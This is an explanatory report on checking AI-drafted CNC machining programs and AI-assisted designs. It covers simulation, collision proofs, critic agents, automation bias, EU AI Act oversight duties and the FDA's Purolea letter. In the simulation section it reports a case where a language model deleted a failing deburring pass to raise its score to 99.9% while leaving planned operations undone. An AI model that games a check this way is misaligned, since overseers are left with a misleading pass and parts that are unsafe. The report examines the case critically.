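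The scores for Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are from first attempts. Each agent could spend $2 per part and got no feedback on its programs. A programmer who simulated the result and asked for corrections would probably do better.

### Five kinds of error

**Syntax errors** are lines that the control cannot read, such as a coordinate that isn't a number. They are the least dangerous kind of error because the control usually stops with an alarm before it cuts anything. The strongest models now rarely make them. In *MillBill*, Opus 5.5 produced a program that the simulator could score for all 100 parts, and Astra did so for all but one. Qwen3.8-27B failed to produce a valid program for 18 parts, with faults such as incorrect arcs and drilling cycles.

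**Geometry errors** are valid commands that send the cutter to the wrong place. The agents in *MillBill* made mistakes mainly when converting coordinates for a block lying on its side and when calculating tool offsets, which allow for the size of the cutter. Suppose M's plate is 40 mm wide and needs a hole 10 mm from its left edge. If the program reverses one axis after the operator turns the block over, the mill drills the hole 10 mm from the right edge, 20 mm from where it belongs.

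A geometry error can also cause a crash. Lee (2026) gives a small example in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*. The cutter moves along a line with positions 0 to 10. The block occupies positions 4 to 6, and a clamp occupies 8 and 9.

```
N10 G00 X3       (rapid move to position 3)
N20 G01 X6 F100  (cut as far as position 6)
N30 G00 X9       (rapid move to position 9)
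```

The first two lines are correct. The third is wrong because it sends the cutter through position 7 and into the clamp at full speed, too quickly for an operator to stop it. The line looks correct by itself because the command is valid and position 9 is within the machine's reach, but the program contains no information about the clamp.

**Errors in cutting conditions** involve the wrong speed, feed or cutter. The missing M3 command belongs here, because without it the machine pushes a stationary cutter into the metal. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that recommended an 8 mm drill for a ¼-20 tap. A tap cuts a thread inside a hole, but this one is 6.35 mm across and would drop through an 8 mm hole without touching the sides. The team's remedy, ARKNESS, looks up facts in machining documents before the model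 answers. On 155 questions, it reduced invented numbers by 22 percentage points.

**Missing features** are harder to spot in the code because every remaining line can be correct. A reader has to compare the program with the drawing to notice that a pocket, for example, is missing.

**A mismatch with the actual set-up** means that the program suits the clamps, cutters and block in the computer but not the ones in the machine. None of these experiments measured how often that happens, so the published scores leave out the kind of error that the operator at S is best placed to find. In simulation, the researchers tested each program on the same set-up they had described to the model, and the Romanian team used the same clamping throughout.

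### Simulation

A simulation that compares the result with the design would have shown the missing pocket before anyone cut aluminium. The simulator in *MillBill* makes this comparison at 600,000 points on the surface of the design. At each point, it checks for material at four distances outwards and four inwards, up to the permitted 0.1 mm. A point counts as excess if there is material at all four outward distances, and as a gouge if there is none at any of the four inward distances. The score is the share of the surface with neither fault. Gouges are worse because further cutting can remove excess material but can't replace missing metal.

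The AI tool can also use the result as feedback. The MillBill system averaged 95.6% with one attempt at each set-up, 97.2% with two and 97.4% with three, so most of the gain came from the first correction.

The score for one of its parts was misleading. The plan had four kinds of operation: flattening the top, roughing out a cavity, milling the rounded corners and deburring, which removes the ragged edges left by cutting. In the first version, the deburring pass cut into the part, leaving 7.5% of the surface gouged. The language model deleted that pass, and the score rose from 92.5% to 99.9%. The software had also skipped the separate operation for the rounded corners because it could not turn that step into a toolpath, so the program that scored 99.9% left out two of the four planned operations. The simulation does not produce burrs, so deleting the deburring pass could not lower the score.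 If this were M's bone plate, somebody would have to find the sharp edges and remove them by hand.

A simulator's result also depends on how it interprets the program. MillBill's simulator treats each coordinate as the position of the cutter's tip, so it would probably give the same score with or without G43. A simulator that reproduces the machine's own control should show the difference. Before relying on any simulator, M could delete G43 from a good program and check whether the simulator reports an error.

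Some things can be checked only by cutting a real part, even after a very detailed simulation. The Romanian researchers machined real parts because surface roughness depends on vibration and other effects that collision software leaves out.

### A proof that the cutter and clamp never meet

Simulation follows the movements in a machine program and checks them for problems. Lee's method is instead meant to prove that no line of the program can bring the cutter and the clamp into the same space. It uses separation logic, a branch of mathematical logic that computer scientists developed to show that two parts of a computer program do not interfere with each other's memory.

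Lee divides the workspace into small cells and gives each one a single label: tool, stock, environment (which includes clamps) or empty. The central symbol is ∗, which means "and, in separate cells". At the start of the three-line program, the workspace is:

Tool{0} ∗ Stock{4, 5, 6} ∗ Clamp{8, 9} ∗ Empty{1, 2, 3, 7, 10}

This statement is true only if no cell appears twice. Before each movement, software works out every cell the cutter will pass through. A rapid move is allowed only if all those cells are empty. A cutting move may also pass through cells of stock, which then become empty. The prover applies these rules line by line.

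| Line | Cells ahead of the cutter | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N10 G00 X3 | 1, 2, 3 | All must be empty | True |
| N20 G01 X6 | 4, 5, 6 | All must be stock or empty | True, and the stock there is now gone |
| N30 G00 X9 | 7, 8, 9 | All must be empty | False, because the clamp is in 8 and 9 |

To allow the third line, the prover would have to accept Tool{8, 9} ∗ Clamp{8, 9}. That is a contradiction, so it rejects the program before the machine moves.

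Suppose the programmer corrects the last line to G00 X7. The only cell ahead is 7, which is empty, so the proof succeeds. The operator then fits the clamp one cell too far to the left, in cells 7 and 8. The cutter hits the clamp, even though the proof is still valid for the set-up in the file.

A safety margin helps with small differences of this kind. With a margin of one cell on each side, the prover treats a cutter at position 7 as filling cells 6 to 8, and it rejects the move because the file puts the clamp in cell 8. The user chooses the margin, though, and a clamp further out of place than it allows can still cause a crash.

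The method can also reject safe moves. In a rapid move the axes may travel at different rates, which makes the path uncertain. Lee therefore counts every cell in the rectangular box between the start and the end. For a diagonal move from (0, 0) to (10, 10), that is all 121 cells of a square, including corners the cutter may never approach. This is a sensible precaution, but a shop that gets many false alarms may start to ignore them.

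*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* connects the prover to a language model. When a proof fails, the prover gives the model the number of the faulty line and the limits of the space where the cutter and the obstacle overlap. The model rewrites that part of the program, perhaps by lifting the cutter first, and the prover checks it again. This could work well because the feedback is much more specific than "collision detected", but the paper only describes a design and leaves the experiments for later.

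A successful proof does not show whether the part will be right. A program that never moves the cutter passes, and so would the one with the deleted pocket. Lee's rules cover variable assignments, rapid moves and straight cuts, so a proof using them would not detect a missing G43.

### Comparing the program with the control screen

Some errors appear only when someone compares the program with the state of the machine. Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025), in *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, gave this comparison to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that can read text and images. They used 16 pairs of programs and screenshots from a lathe, a machine that spins the workpiece against a cutter. Of the three lights that mattered on the screen, one shows that the collet, the sleeve that grips the workpiece, is closed, and the other two show that the machine has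 found its reference position along each of its two axes.

The model had to apply simple rules. For example, a program that starts the spindle needs a closed collet, because a loose workpiece could fly out. The researchers ran four versions of the test, with and without worked examples and with and without an enlarged view of the lights.

GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether the program was valid in 14 or 15 of the 16 cases, and whether it suited the state of the machine in 10 to 12. It did worst on the collet light, which it read correctly in 5 to 11 cases, depending on the version. The light was on, indicating a closed collet, in nine of the 16 screenshots, so a system that always answered "closed" would have been right nine times, more often than two of the four versions.

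Newer models probably read screens better, and 16 cases are too few for a firm estimate. A more basic limit is that a screen shows only what the control has detected, so it can reveal an open collet but not a poor grip. If the control can send what it detects as data, a few lines of ordinary software can make the same comparison without interpreting a picture.

### A second agent as critic

Another approach is to have one AI agent check another's work. GPT-4o did a simple version of this when it found the three planted errors. The risk is that the checking agent misses errors, as GPT-3.5 did. Anyone who relied on its approval would have run the program with all three errors still in it.

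*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA, a system that gives the critic stricter rules. MAKA is built to suggest small corrections to the machining of titanium rotor blades. One agent interprets the engineer's question and passes it on, a second calculates the answer with ordinary software, and a third looks up machining knowledge.

The critic then applies four tests. The answer must address the question. Every number must come from a recorded calculation, and every claim about good practice must have a source. Any correction must stay within set limits and have the right sign. The critic can accept the answer, send it back or refer it to a person. After a fixed number of attempts, it must refer the problem to a person, so an agent can't get a bad answer through by repeating it. An engineer still has to approve the answers that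 the critic accepts.

Hoang and colleagues measured 16 finished blades and used the results to test the system. It ran the right calculations up to 87.5 percentage points more often than a single model with the same software. The gain comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed. The suggested corrections, tested only in simulation, reduced the predicted error from roughly 0.25 mm to about 0.025 mm over most of the blade.

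The rules should catch invented numbers and unusually large corrections, but they depend on the data and the limits being right. For these blades the cutter is at an angle of 25 degrees, so the system splits a correction of 0.10 mm into 0.091 mm of length and 0.042 mm of radius. If an agent reverses the sign, the correction doubles the error. The critic can catch this mistake by comparing the sign with the convention in the file, but if the convention is wrong, the correction passes every test.

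The same problem affects M and S if they combine these checks. If a simulation and a proof take the clamp's position from the same set-up file, both will miss a mistake in that file, and so will a critic that reads their results. Before the first cut, S can find the block's actual position with the mill's touch probe, measure the clamps, and rerun the simulation with those positions. That would probably prevent more crashes than another AI check of the same file.

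## Does a human check catch the errors?

A human check catches many errors but misses a good share, and people tend to miss more when a machine that is usually right has checked first. At S, an operator can add a lot of safety by measuring the real clamp, but one who only rereads what the software has approved will probably add little and may still take the blame for a crash. Researchers have mostly studied inspectors, doctors and volunteers, so their figures are a rough guide for a machine shop.

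### What inspectors miss on their own

Inspectors make a lot of mistakes even without AI. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the error rate at 20–30% for most inspection tasks, although it can fall to 1 in 1,000 for very simple ones. Missed defects are much more common than false alarms. M might inspect its plates with liquid penetrant testing, which uses a dye to make surface cracks visible. The paper cites a detection rate of around 50% for that method.

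In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. Anyone who rejects parts that freely will catch more bad ones, so the 85% is less impressive than it looks. Using the inspectors' confidence to decide which parts needed another look was not an effective way to improve accuracy, presumably because an inspector who overlooks a defect feels sure that the part is fine.

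### Checking after a machine has checked

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A person may follow wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, long before language models.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) used a factory task to study overlooked problems. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five of the last 24 defects.

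People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, missing 16%, while people checking after the robot found 3.3, missing 34%, or about twice as many. Both groups looked at almost the whole of every board and took their time, so a supervisor watching them would have seen nothing wrong. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

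Even so, a robot and a person together probably did better than a person alone. If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, each pair found about 22 of the last 24 defects. A person who found 84% of all defects would have found about 20.

The students had little practice, and three perfect rounds from the robot may have relaxed them more than a machine that regularly made small mistakes would have. But people treat reliable colleagues much the same way. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than someone working alone.

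Something similar may happen on real production lines. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an AI inspection cell for kitchen hoods at the Silverline factory. Operators using the cell looked at the component 82% fewer times during inspection, which the paper counts as a lower visual workload. The cell detected defects with about 85% accuracy. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, so looking less may have done little harm. Looking less would have been a serious problem if most of the errors had been missed defects.

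### When the advice is wrong

Wrong advice can do more damage than a missing warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

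Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, the experts dropped a correct judgement for a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected their own mistake 29 times. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in an identification task in 9.0% of cases among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

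The 7% differs from the radiologists' results partly because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, while the radiologists' figures cover only the mammograms with wrong advice. The tissue experts also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them from its errors.

People also seem less prone to automation bias when the task is part of their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts on tasks that fitted their work. An operator at S, who stands next to the machine, has more reason to check than an online worker paid by the task.

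In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI tool to review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when the other side does not respond. They relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and were generally more accurate than the tool alone or people without it. They assessed each legal requirement separately, which may have helped. M could similarly have its engineer check each hole and pocket in the drawing against the simulated part.

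What the checker sees also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people check facts. Showing them the evidence an AI had gathered, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on questions the AI got right. On questions the AI got wrong, the evidence did not lower their accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without help. For M, this suggests showing the engineer the simulated part and the measured differences before any message that the program has passed.

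Effort is another likely cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. At S, accepting a program takes one button press, while rejecting it may mean a phone call to M and a late batch.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that experiments in this field mostly use artificial checking tasks, so all these numbers warrant some caution. Researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

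### Two checks on 1,000 jobs

Suppose S receives 1,000 new jobs, and ten of the programs would cause a dangerous movement, such as driving the cutter into a clamp. A simulation catches 90% of the dangerous programs, so one reaches the machine. If the operator catches 70% of the dangerous programs that get that far, the expected number of dangerous starts is:

10 × (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.3

That is one dangerous start in about 3,300 jobs. If the operator catches only 30% of the errors, the rate rises to one in about 1,400. The inputs are invented, although the 70% catch rate is close to the 66% that the students managed after the robot.

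Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the operator is as good at catching the programs the simulation missed as at catching the rest. Suppose the set-up file puts a clamp in the wrong place, and the operator checks the program against a set-up sheet printed from that file. This operator might catch seven of the ten dangerous programs, but the simulation could also catch all seven, and the one it missed would still get through.

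| Operator's catch rate across all ten programs | Dangerous starts if the checks miss errors independently | Dangerous starts if the operator misses everything the simulation missed |
|---|---|---|
| No operator check | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In the last column the operator adds no safety, however high the overall catch rate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a strong overlap of this kind. On 76 questions that an AI got wrong, people without help were right only 19.3% of the time. One form of AI help raised this to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator who caught 19.3% of what the simulation missed would leave 0.8 dangerous starts.

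Those were questions on which the AI had low confidence, so they were probably hard for everyone. A misplaced clamp is hard to detect in a simulation that uses the wrong file, but it can be easy to detect at the machine with a ruler. An operator who catches only three of the ten dangerous programs could therefore still prevent every crash, if those three include the one the simulation missed.

The simulation also means that few dangerous programs reach the operator. If it raises no false alarms, the operator sees one dangerous program among 991. At 20 new programs a week, that is about one a year, which gives the operator very little practice at spotting them. See and colleagues warn that automation can turn active inspection into passive supervision, in which people find it harder to stay alert.

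A better simulation can leave S no safer. Suppose S buys one that catches 95% of dangerous programs, but the operator then checks less carefully and catches only 30% of the rest, down from 70%. The expected number of dangerous starts becomes 10 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.35, slightly more than before. With these numbers, the simulation has to catch nearly 96% of dangerous programs just to keep S as safe as it was.

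Telling the operator to reject anything doubtful would stop safe jobs too. If the operator rejected 35% of good jobs, as See's inspectors did with good parts, S would stop about 350 safe jobs to catch less than one dangerous program, which few shops would tolerate for long.

### The moral crumple zone

When a dangerous start gets past the check, the operator is the person who pressed the button. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that human had little control over it. In this comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

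One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply could not replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

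Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged filter, and the designers had left out the display the operators needed. S's operator would be in a similar position if M sent a program with a wrong clamp position and a report that the simulation had passed.

Elish's other main case, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, is about pilots' skill. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice at flying by hand in an emergency. Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

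Sometimes the machine is blamed for an accident rather than the operator. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had already traced the fault to the software by the time the public heard about it, and the technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned. This suggests that S should, as a precaution, record the program version, the simulation result and what the operator could see at the start, so that an investigator can examine more than the last button press.

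Elish writes about public blame, which is separate from an operator's legal exposure. The argument also doesn't show that human checks are useless. An operator who catches 70% of the remaining dangerous programs prevents most of the crashes and can still be unfairly blamed for the rest.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by giving everyone a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty tool on the grounds that a person will check it, and the agency and the vendor can both blame that person when the tool fails.

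Working conditions are part of the problem. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency adopts the tool.

Green writes about government decisions, such as who receives a benefit, where an overseer may never learn whether a decision was right. Errors at a milling machine are often easier to see. A ruler can show that a clamp is 20 mm from its planned position. The objection applies more strongly to M's engineer, who has to judge whether an AI-drafted plate is strong enough and may not learn for years whether that judgment was right.

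The usual reply is that oversight works under the right conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says the effectiveness of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. To meet these conditions, S's operator needs competence, information, time and the power to refuse.

There is fairly good evidence that competence helps people catch AI errors. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than the beginners, although they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with it. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training cut the odds of automation bias to about a tenth, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few people. In *Human-AI Collaborative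 Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), wrong AI descriptions made people less accurate at finding defects in video games, and detailed background knowledge made up for some of the loss.

The person checking needs information that the AI tool did not produce, such as the drawing and the measured position of the clamp. They need enough time for the check and for any argument that follows. They also need the power to refuse, even when the clamp later turns out to be fine.

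Green and the defenders of oversight disagree less than it seems, since both would want evidence that a particular check works. S could collect some by having a supervisor occasionally plant an error in a job, such as a wrong clamp position or a missing tool length, with the machine locked off. The supervisor would then count how many the operators find. If they find only three in ten, S should stop relying on the check and add a sensor or a probe.

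### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets oversight rules for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 covers how the provider, the company that supplies the system under its own name, must design it. Article 26 covers the duties of the deployer, the company that uses it. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* matches the four conditions as follows.

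| Condition | Article 14, for the provider | Article 26, for the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do | Overseers must have competence and training |
| Information | The overseer must be able to monitor the system and interpret its output | No separate requirement for the overseer |
| Power to refuse | The overseer must be able to disregard, override or stop the system | Overseers must have authority |
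| Time | No mention | No mention, though "necessary support" may include it |

Article 26 does not explicitly require that the person checking have enough time, which is the omission Green complains about. A regulator could reasonably read "necessary support" to include time, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A company that gives a well-trained person two minutes per program could therefore argue that it complies.

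Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough. Both the workplace and the software contribute to the bias, yet the duty to enable this awareness falls on the provider, who doesn't set the operator's schedule. Awareness is also hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes there is no clear standard for when an overseer recognises the bias or when oversight is effective.

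Article 14 requires a second person in one case, the use of certain biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement. Separate verification matters because people check much less carefully when they can see that someone else has already checked.

Most of this will probably not apply directly to M and S. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), AI that serves only purposes such as performance or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. An AI tool that drafts machine programs in an office may well fall outside the high-risk rules on that basis, but AI that detects a hand near the cutter would not.

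The Omnibus also took machinery out of the direct scope of both articles. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the European Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the section of the Act containing Article 14. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 26 is not among the provisions they have to reflect, so its duty to give overseers competence, training and authority may not carry over to AI in machinery.

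EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change deeply concerning. The concern seems justified for human checks in particular, because better machine design cannot make up for an operator who has no time to check.

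The Act's amended Article 4 applies more widely. It requires companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level. M would therefore have to help its engineer understand V's tool, but the article does not require M to give the engineer enough time to check its output.

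## Who may release an AI-assisted design or product?

An AI tool may draft a design, a production procedure or an inspection plan, but a person or unit with release authority has to accept it before anyone relies on it. Medicines law strictly limits who that can be, while the rules for devices such as M's bone plate leave most of the choice to M. Neither exempts documents written by software. A small drug company in Michigan learned this in April 2026.

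### What a release signature certifies

When M's quality manager signs for a batch of 200 plates, the signature records that the manager examined the evidence M's procedures require, such as measurements and material certificates, and judged it good enough. It doesn't guarantee that no plate will break. Anyone who later doubts the decision can review that evidence and question the manager.

US rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, require a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as authorship, review or approval. The meaning needs care when software drafted the document. If V's tool wrote the inspection plan and M's engineer signs as its author, readers may infer that the engineer chose each measurement. Signing as reviewer is more accurate, and the quality manager can then see that only one person has thought about the plan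 so far.

Companies usually keep release separate from production because managers judge production staff on output and delivery dates. A supervisor with a late order has a reason to see a borderline hole as acceptable. Someone who misread the drawing while making the part will probably also misread it while checking. ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical-device companies, therefore requires management to give the people who verify work the independence and authority they need.

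The drawback of this independence is that an outsider knows less about the batch than the people who made it and depends on their records. The independence can also be purely formal. Suppose V's tool drafts the inspection plan and then summarises the results for the quality manager, who reads only the summary. The manager is independent of production but still depends on the tool, and any measurement missing from the plan will also be missing from the summary.

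### Releasing a design

Since 2 February 2026, the US device rules in 21 CFR Part 820 have incorporated ISO 13485, so M can use largely the same design procedure in the United States and Europe. The standard requires M to approve design results before releasing them and distinguishes three kinds of check.

In a design review, people from the departments concerned examine the design for problems at planned stages. Verification tests whether the design meets its written requirements, and validation tests whether the product works for its intended use.

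Suppose M's requirements state that the plate must survive a million loads of 600 newtons, roughly the weight of a 61 kg person. M tests six plates and all of them survive, so verification succeeds. But if the 600 newtons came from patients standing still, walking may load the plate more heavily, and tests at 600 newtons won't reveal the problem. Validation should catch the mistake because it starts from the patient's needs rather than the specified load. Under ISO 13485, M must validate representative products, such as plates from the first production batch, so even a good simulation cannot be the only evidence.

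M's verification also has to justify its sample size, which is easy to overlook in a well-written AI draft. If a share R of all plates would survive the test, the chance that n plates all survive is Rⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% for six plates gives:

R⁶ = 0.05, so R ≈ 0.61

Six successes show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 61% of plates would survive. To show with the same confidence that at least 95% would survive, M would need to test 59 plates without a failure. Companies often use fewer samples by testing the weakest size at a higher load, but somebody has to justify that approach. If V's tool writes "six samples" in the test plan, the reviewer should ask what that number is based on.

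The old US rules required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 requires representatives of the departments concerned and other specialists, but is less clear about the need for an independent reviewer. M would be wise to keep one for AI-drafted designs, because an engineer who has spent a week refining a tool's proposal may be as attached to it as to their own work.

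ISO 13485 also requires M to validate the software it uses in its quality system, and to match the effort to the risk. M could give V's tool a few old designs with known faults and see whether its drafts repeat them. The results would show the reviewer where to look first, but would not replace the checks on each new plate.

#### Staying in responsible charge

US states license professional engineers and commonly require them to be in responsible charge of any work they seal, which means directly controlling and personally supervising it. Licensing boards discipline engineers for "plan stamping", or sealing drawings that someone else prepared without their supervision. Many states exempt engineers who design products for their employer, so M's engineer may not need a licence.

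Responsible charge is still a useful test of whether an engineer should sign an AI-assisted design. M's engineer should set the loads and limits before the tool runs, be able to explain the main choices in the result, and be free to change them. Approving a finished design after a quick look would be close to plan stamping, even if the design was good.

A simple calculation that takes a minute and doesn't depend on the tool can help the engineer stay in control. When a flat strip bends under a given load, the stress in it is inversely proportional to the square of its thickness. If V's tool thins the plate from 4 mm to 3 mm, the stress under the same load rises by a factor of (4/3)², or about 1.78. The calculation ignores the screw holes, which raise the stress further. An engineer who knows this will want a good reason for the change before reading any of the tool's simulation results.

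### Releasing finished devices

ISO 13485 requires M to complete its planned checks before releasing the plates and to record who authorised the release. The standard lets M choose that person, who could be its quality manager if the manager is competent for the work.

Article 15 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs either four years of experience with device regulation or quality systems, or one year of such experience and a relevant degree. Larger manufacturers must have the person within their organisation, while small ones may use an outside expert who is permanently and continuously available.

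The Article 15 person must ensure that devices are appropriately checked before release. Article 15 doesn't require this person to sign for each batch, so M's quality manager can keep doing that. If M wants an AI tool to compare the measurements with the drawing, the Article 15 person must be satisfied that this is an appropriate check. The company may not put the person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly, a protection that matters most when they hold up a large order.

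### Releasing medicines

Medicines have stricter rules, partly because a patient cannot see whether a tablet contains the right dose. In the United States, 21 CFR 211.22 requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. The unit must also approve or reject procedures and specifications that affect the drug's quality. It can be one person, and its authority covers drugs that another company makes under contract.

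A neighbouring rule, 21 CFR 211.186, requires one person to prepare and sign the master production record, the recipe for making each batch, and a second person to check and sign it independently. This rests on the assumption that the first person knows why each step is there. If an AI tool writes the recipe and the first person simply signs it, the second person may be the only one who has read it properly.

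Under EU Directive 2001/83/EC, an individual called the Qualified Person must certify that each batch of a medicine was made and checked in line with the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person normally needs a university degree in pharmacy or a related science and practical experience in medicine production. The company must inform the regulator if it replaces them. They may rely on other people's tests and confirmations, but they remain responsible for the certification.

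Stassen (2025), in *The European Qualified Person*, argues that AI can help with predictions and unusual results but cannot currently replace the Qualified Person's scientific judgement or legal accountability. Better AI could weaken the claim about judgement, perhaps quite soon for narrow tasks such as spotting a drifting measurement, but replacing the person's legal accountability would require a change in the law, however good the AI became.

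No such change appears to be coming. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* reports that the European Union's newly reformed medicines legislation moves the Qualified Person's qualification conditions to an annex but doesn't make them much easier to meet.

### The Purolea letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, inspected the company in October 2025. The resulting warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2 April 2026), has a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI. Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI* describes it as the FDA's first warning letter on manufacturing practice to cite such use.

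The company told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. The FDA found that the company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, which violated 21 CFR 211.22(c).

The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, which means showing that a production process reliably makes a product that meets its specifications. The company replied that it had not known validation was required because the AI agent's output had never included this requirement.

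Testing finished products can't make up for missing process validation. Suppose poor mixing leaves 5% of the tubes in a batch of ointment with the wrong dose, and the company tests ten tubes from the batch. The chance that all ten have the right dose is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the company would probably release the bad batch. In process validation, the company would look for the mixing problem itself, for example by sampling the top, middle and bottom of the tank over several batches.

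#### Which findings concerned AI

Most of the letter has nothing to do with AI.

| Finding | Rule the FDA cited | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate review of AI-written specifications, procedures and production records | 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Agents wrote the documents |
| No process validation before distribution | 21 CFR 211.100 | The company said its agent had not mentioned the requirement |
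| Failure to ensure review of batch records before release | 21 CFR 211.22(a) | None mentioned |
| No microbiological tests before release | 21 CFR 211.165(b) | None mentioned |
| Inadequate tests of ingredients | 21 CFR 211.84(d) | None mentioned |
| Insects, filth and leaves in the building | Section 501(a)(2)(A) of the federal drug law | None mentioned |
| Sale of unapproved new drugs | Section 505(a) of the same law | None mentioned |

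A company that copied its procedures from an old textbook without reading them would have broken the same rules. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), had the impression that the FDA accepts AI drafting and that it objected to the lack of review. She thought nobody at the firm the FDA warned knew enough about manufacturing rules to notice that the AI was wrong.

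Hubmayr sees the case as an example of automation bias, caused by documents that looked complete. That may be partly right, but ignorance explains the case at least as well, since a reviewer who has never heard of process validation won't notice that it is missing, even from a poor draft. The published letter does not show what the company asked its agent, so the agent may have given bad advice or may never have been asked the right question.

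A reviewer who reads only the draft is unlikely to notice the omission, as with the pocket that ChatGPT deleted from a milling program. It is safer to list what the regulation requires first, and then find where the draft meets each requirement.

#### What the FDA now requires

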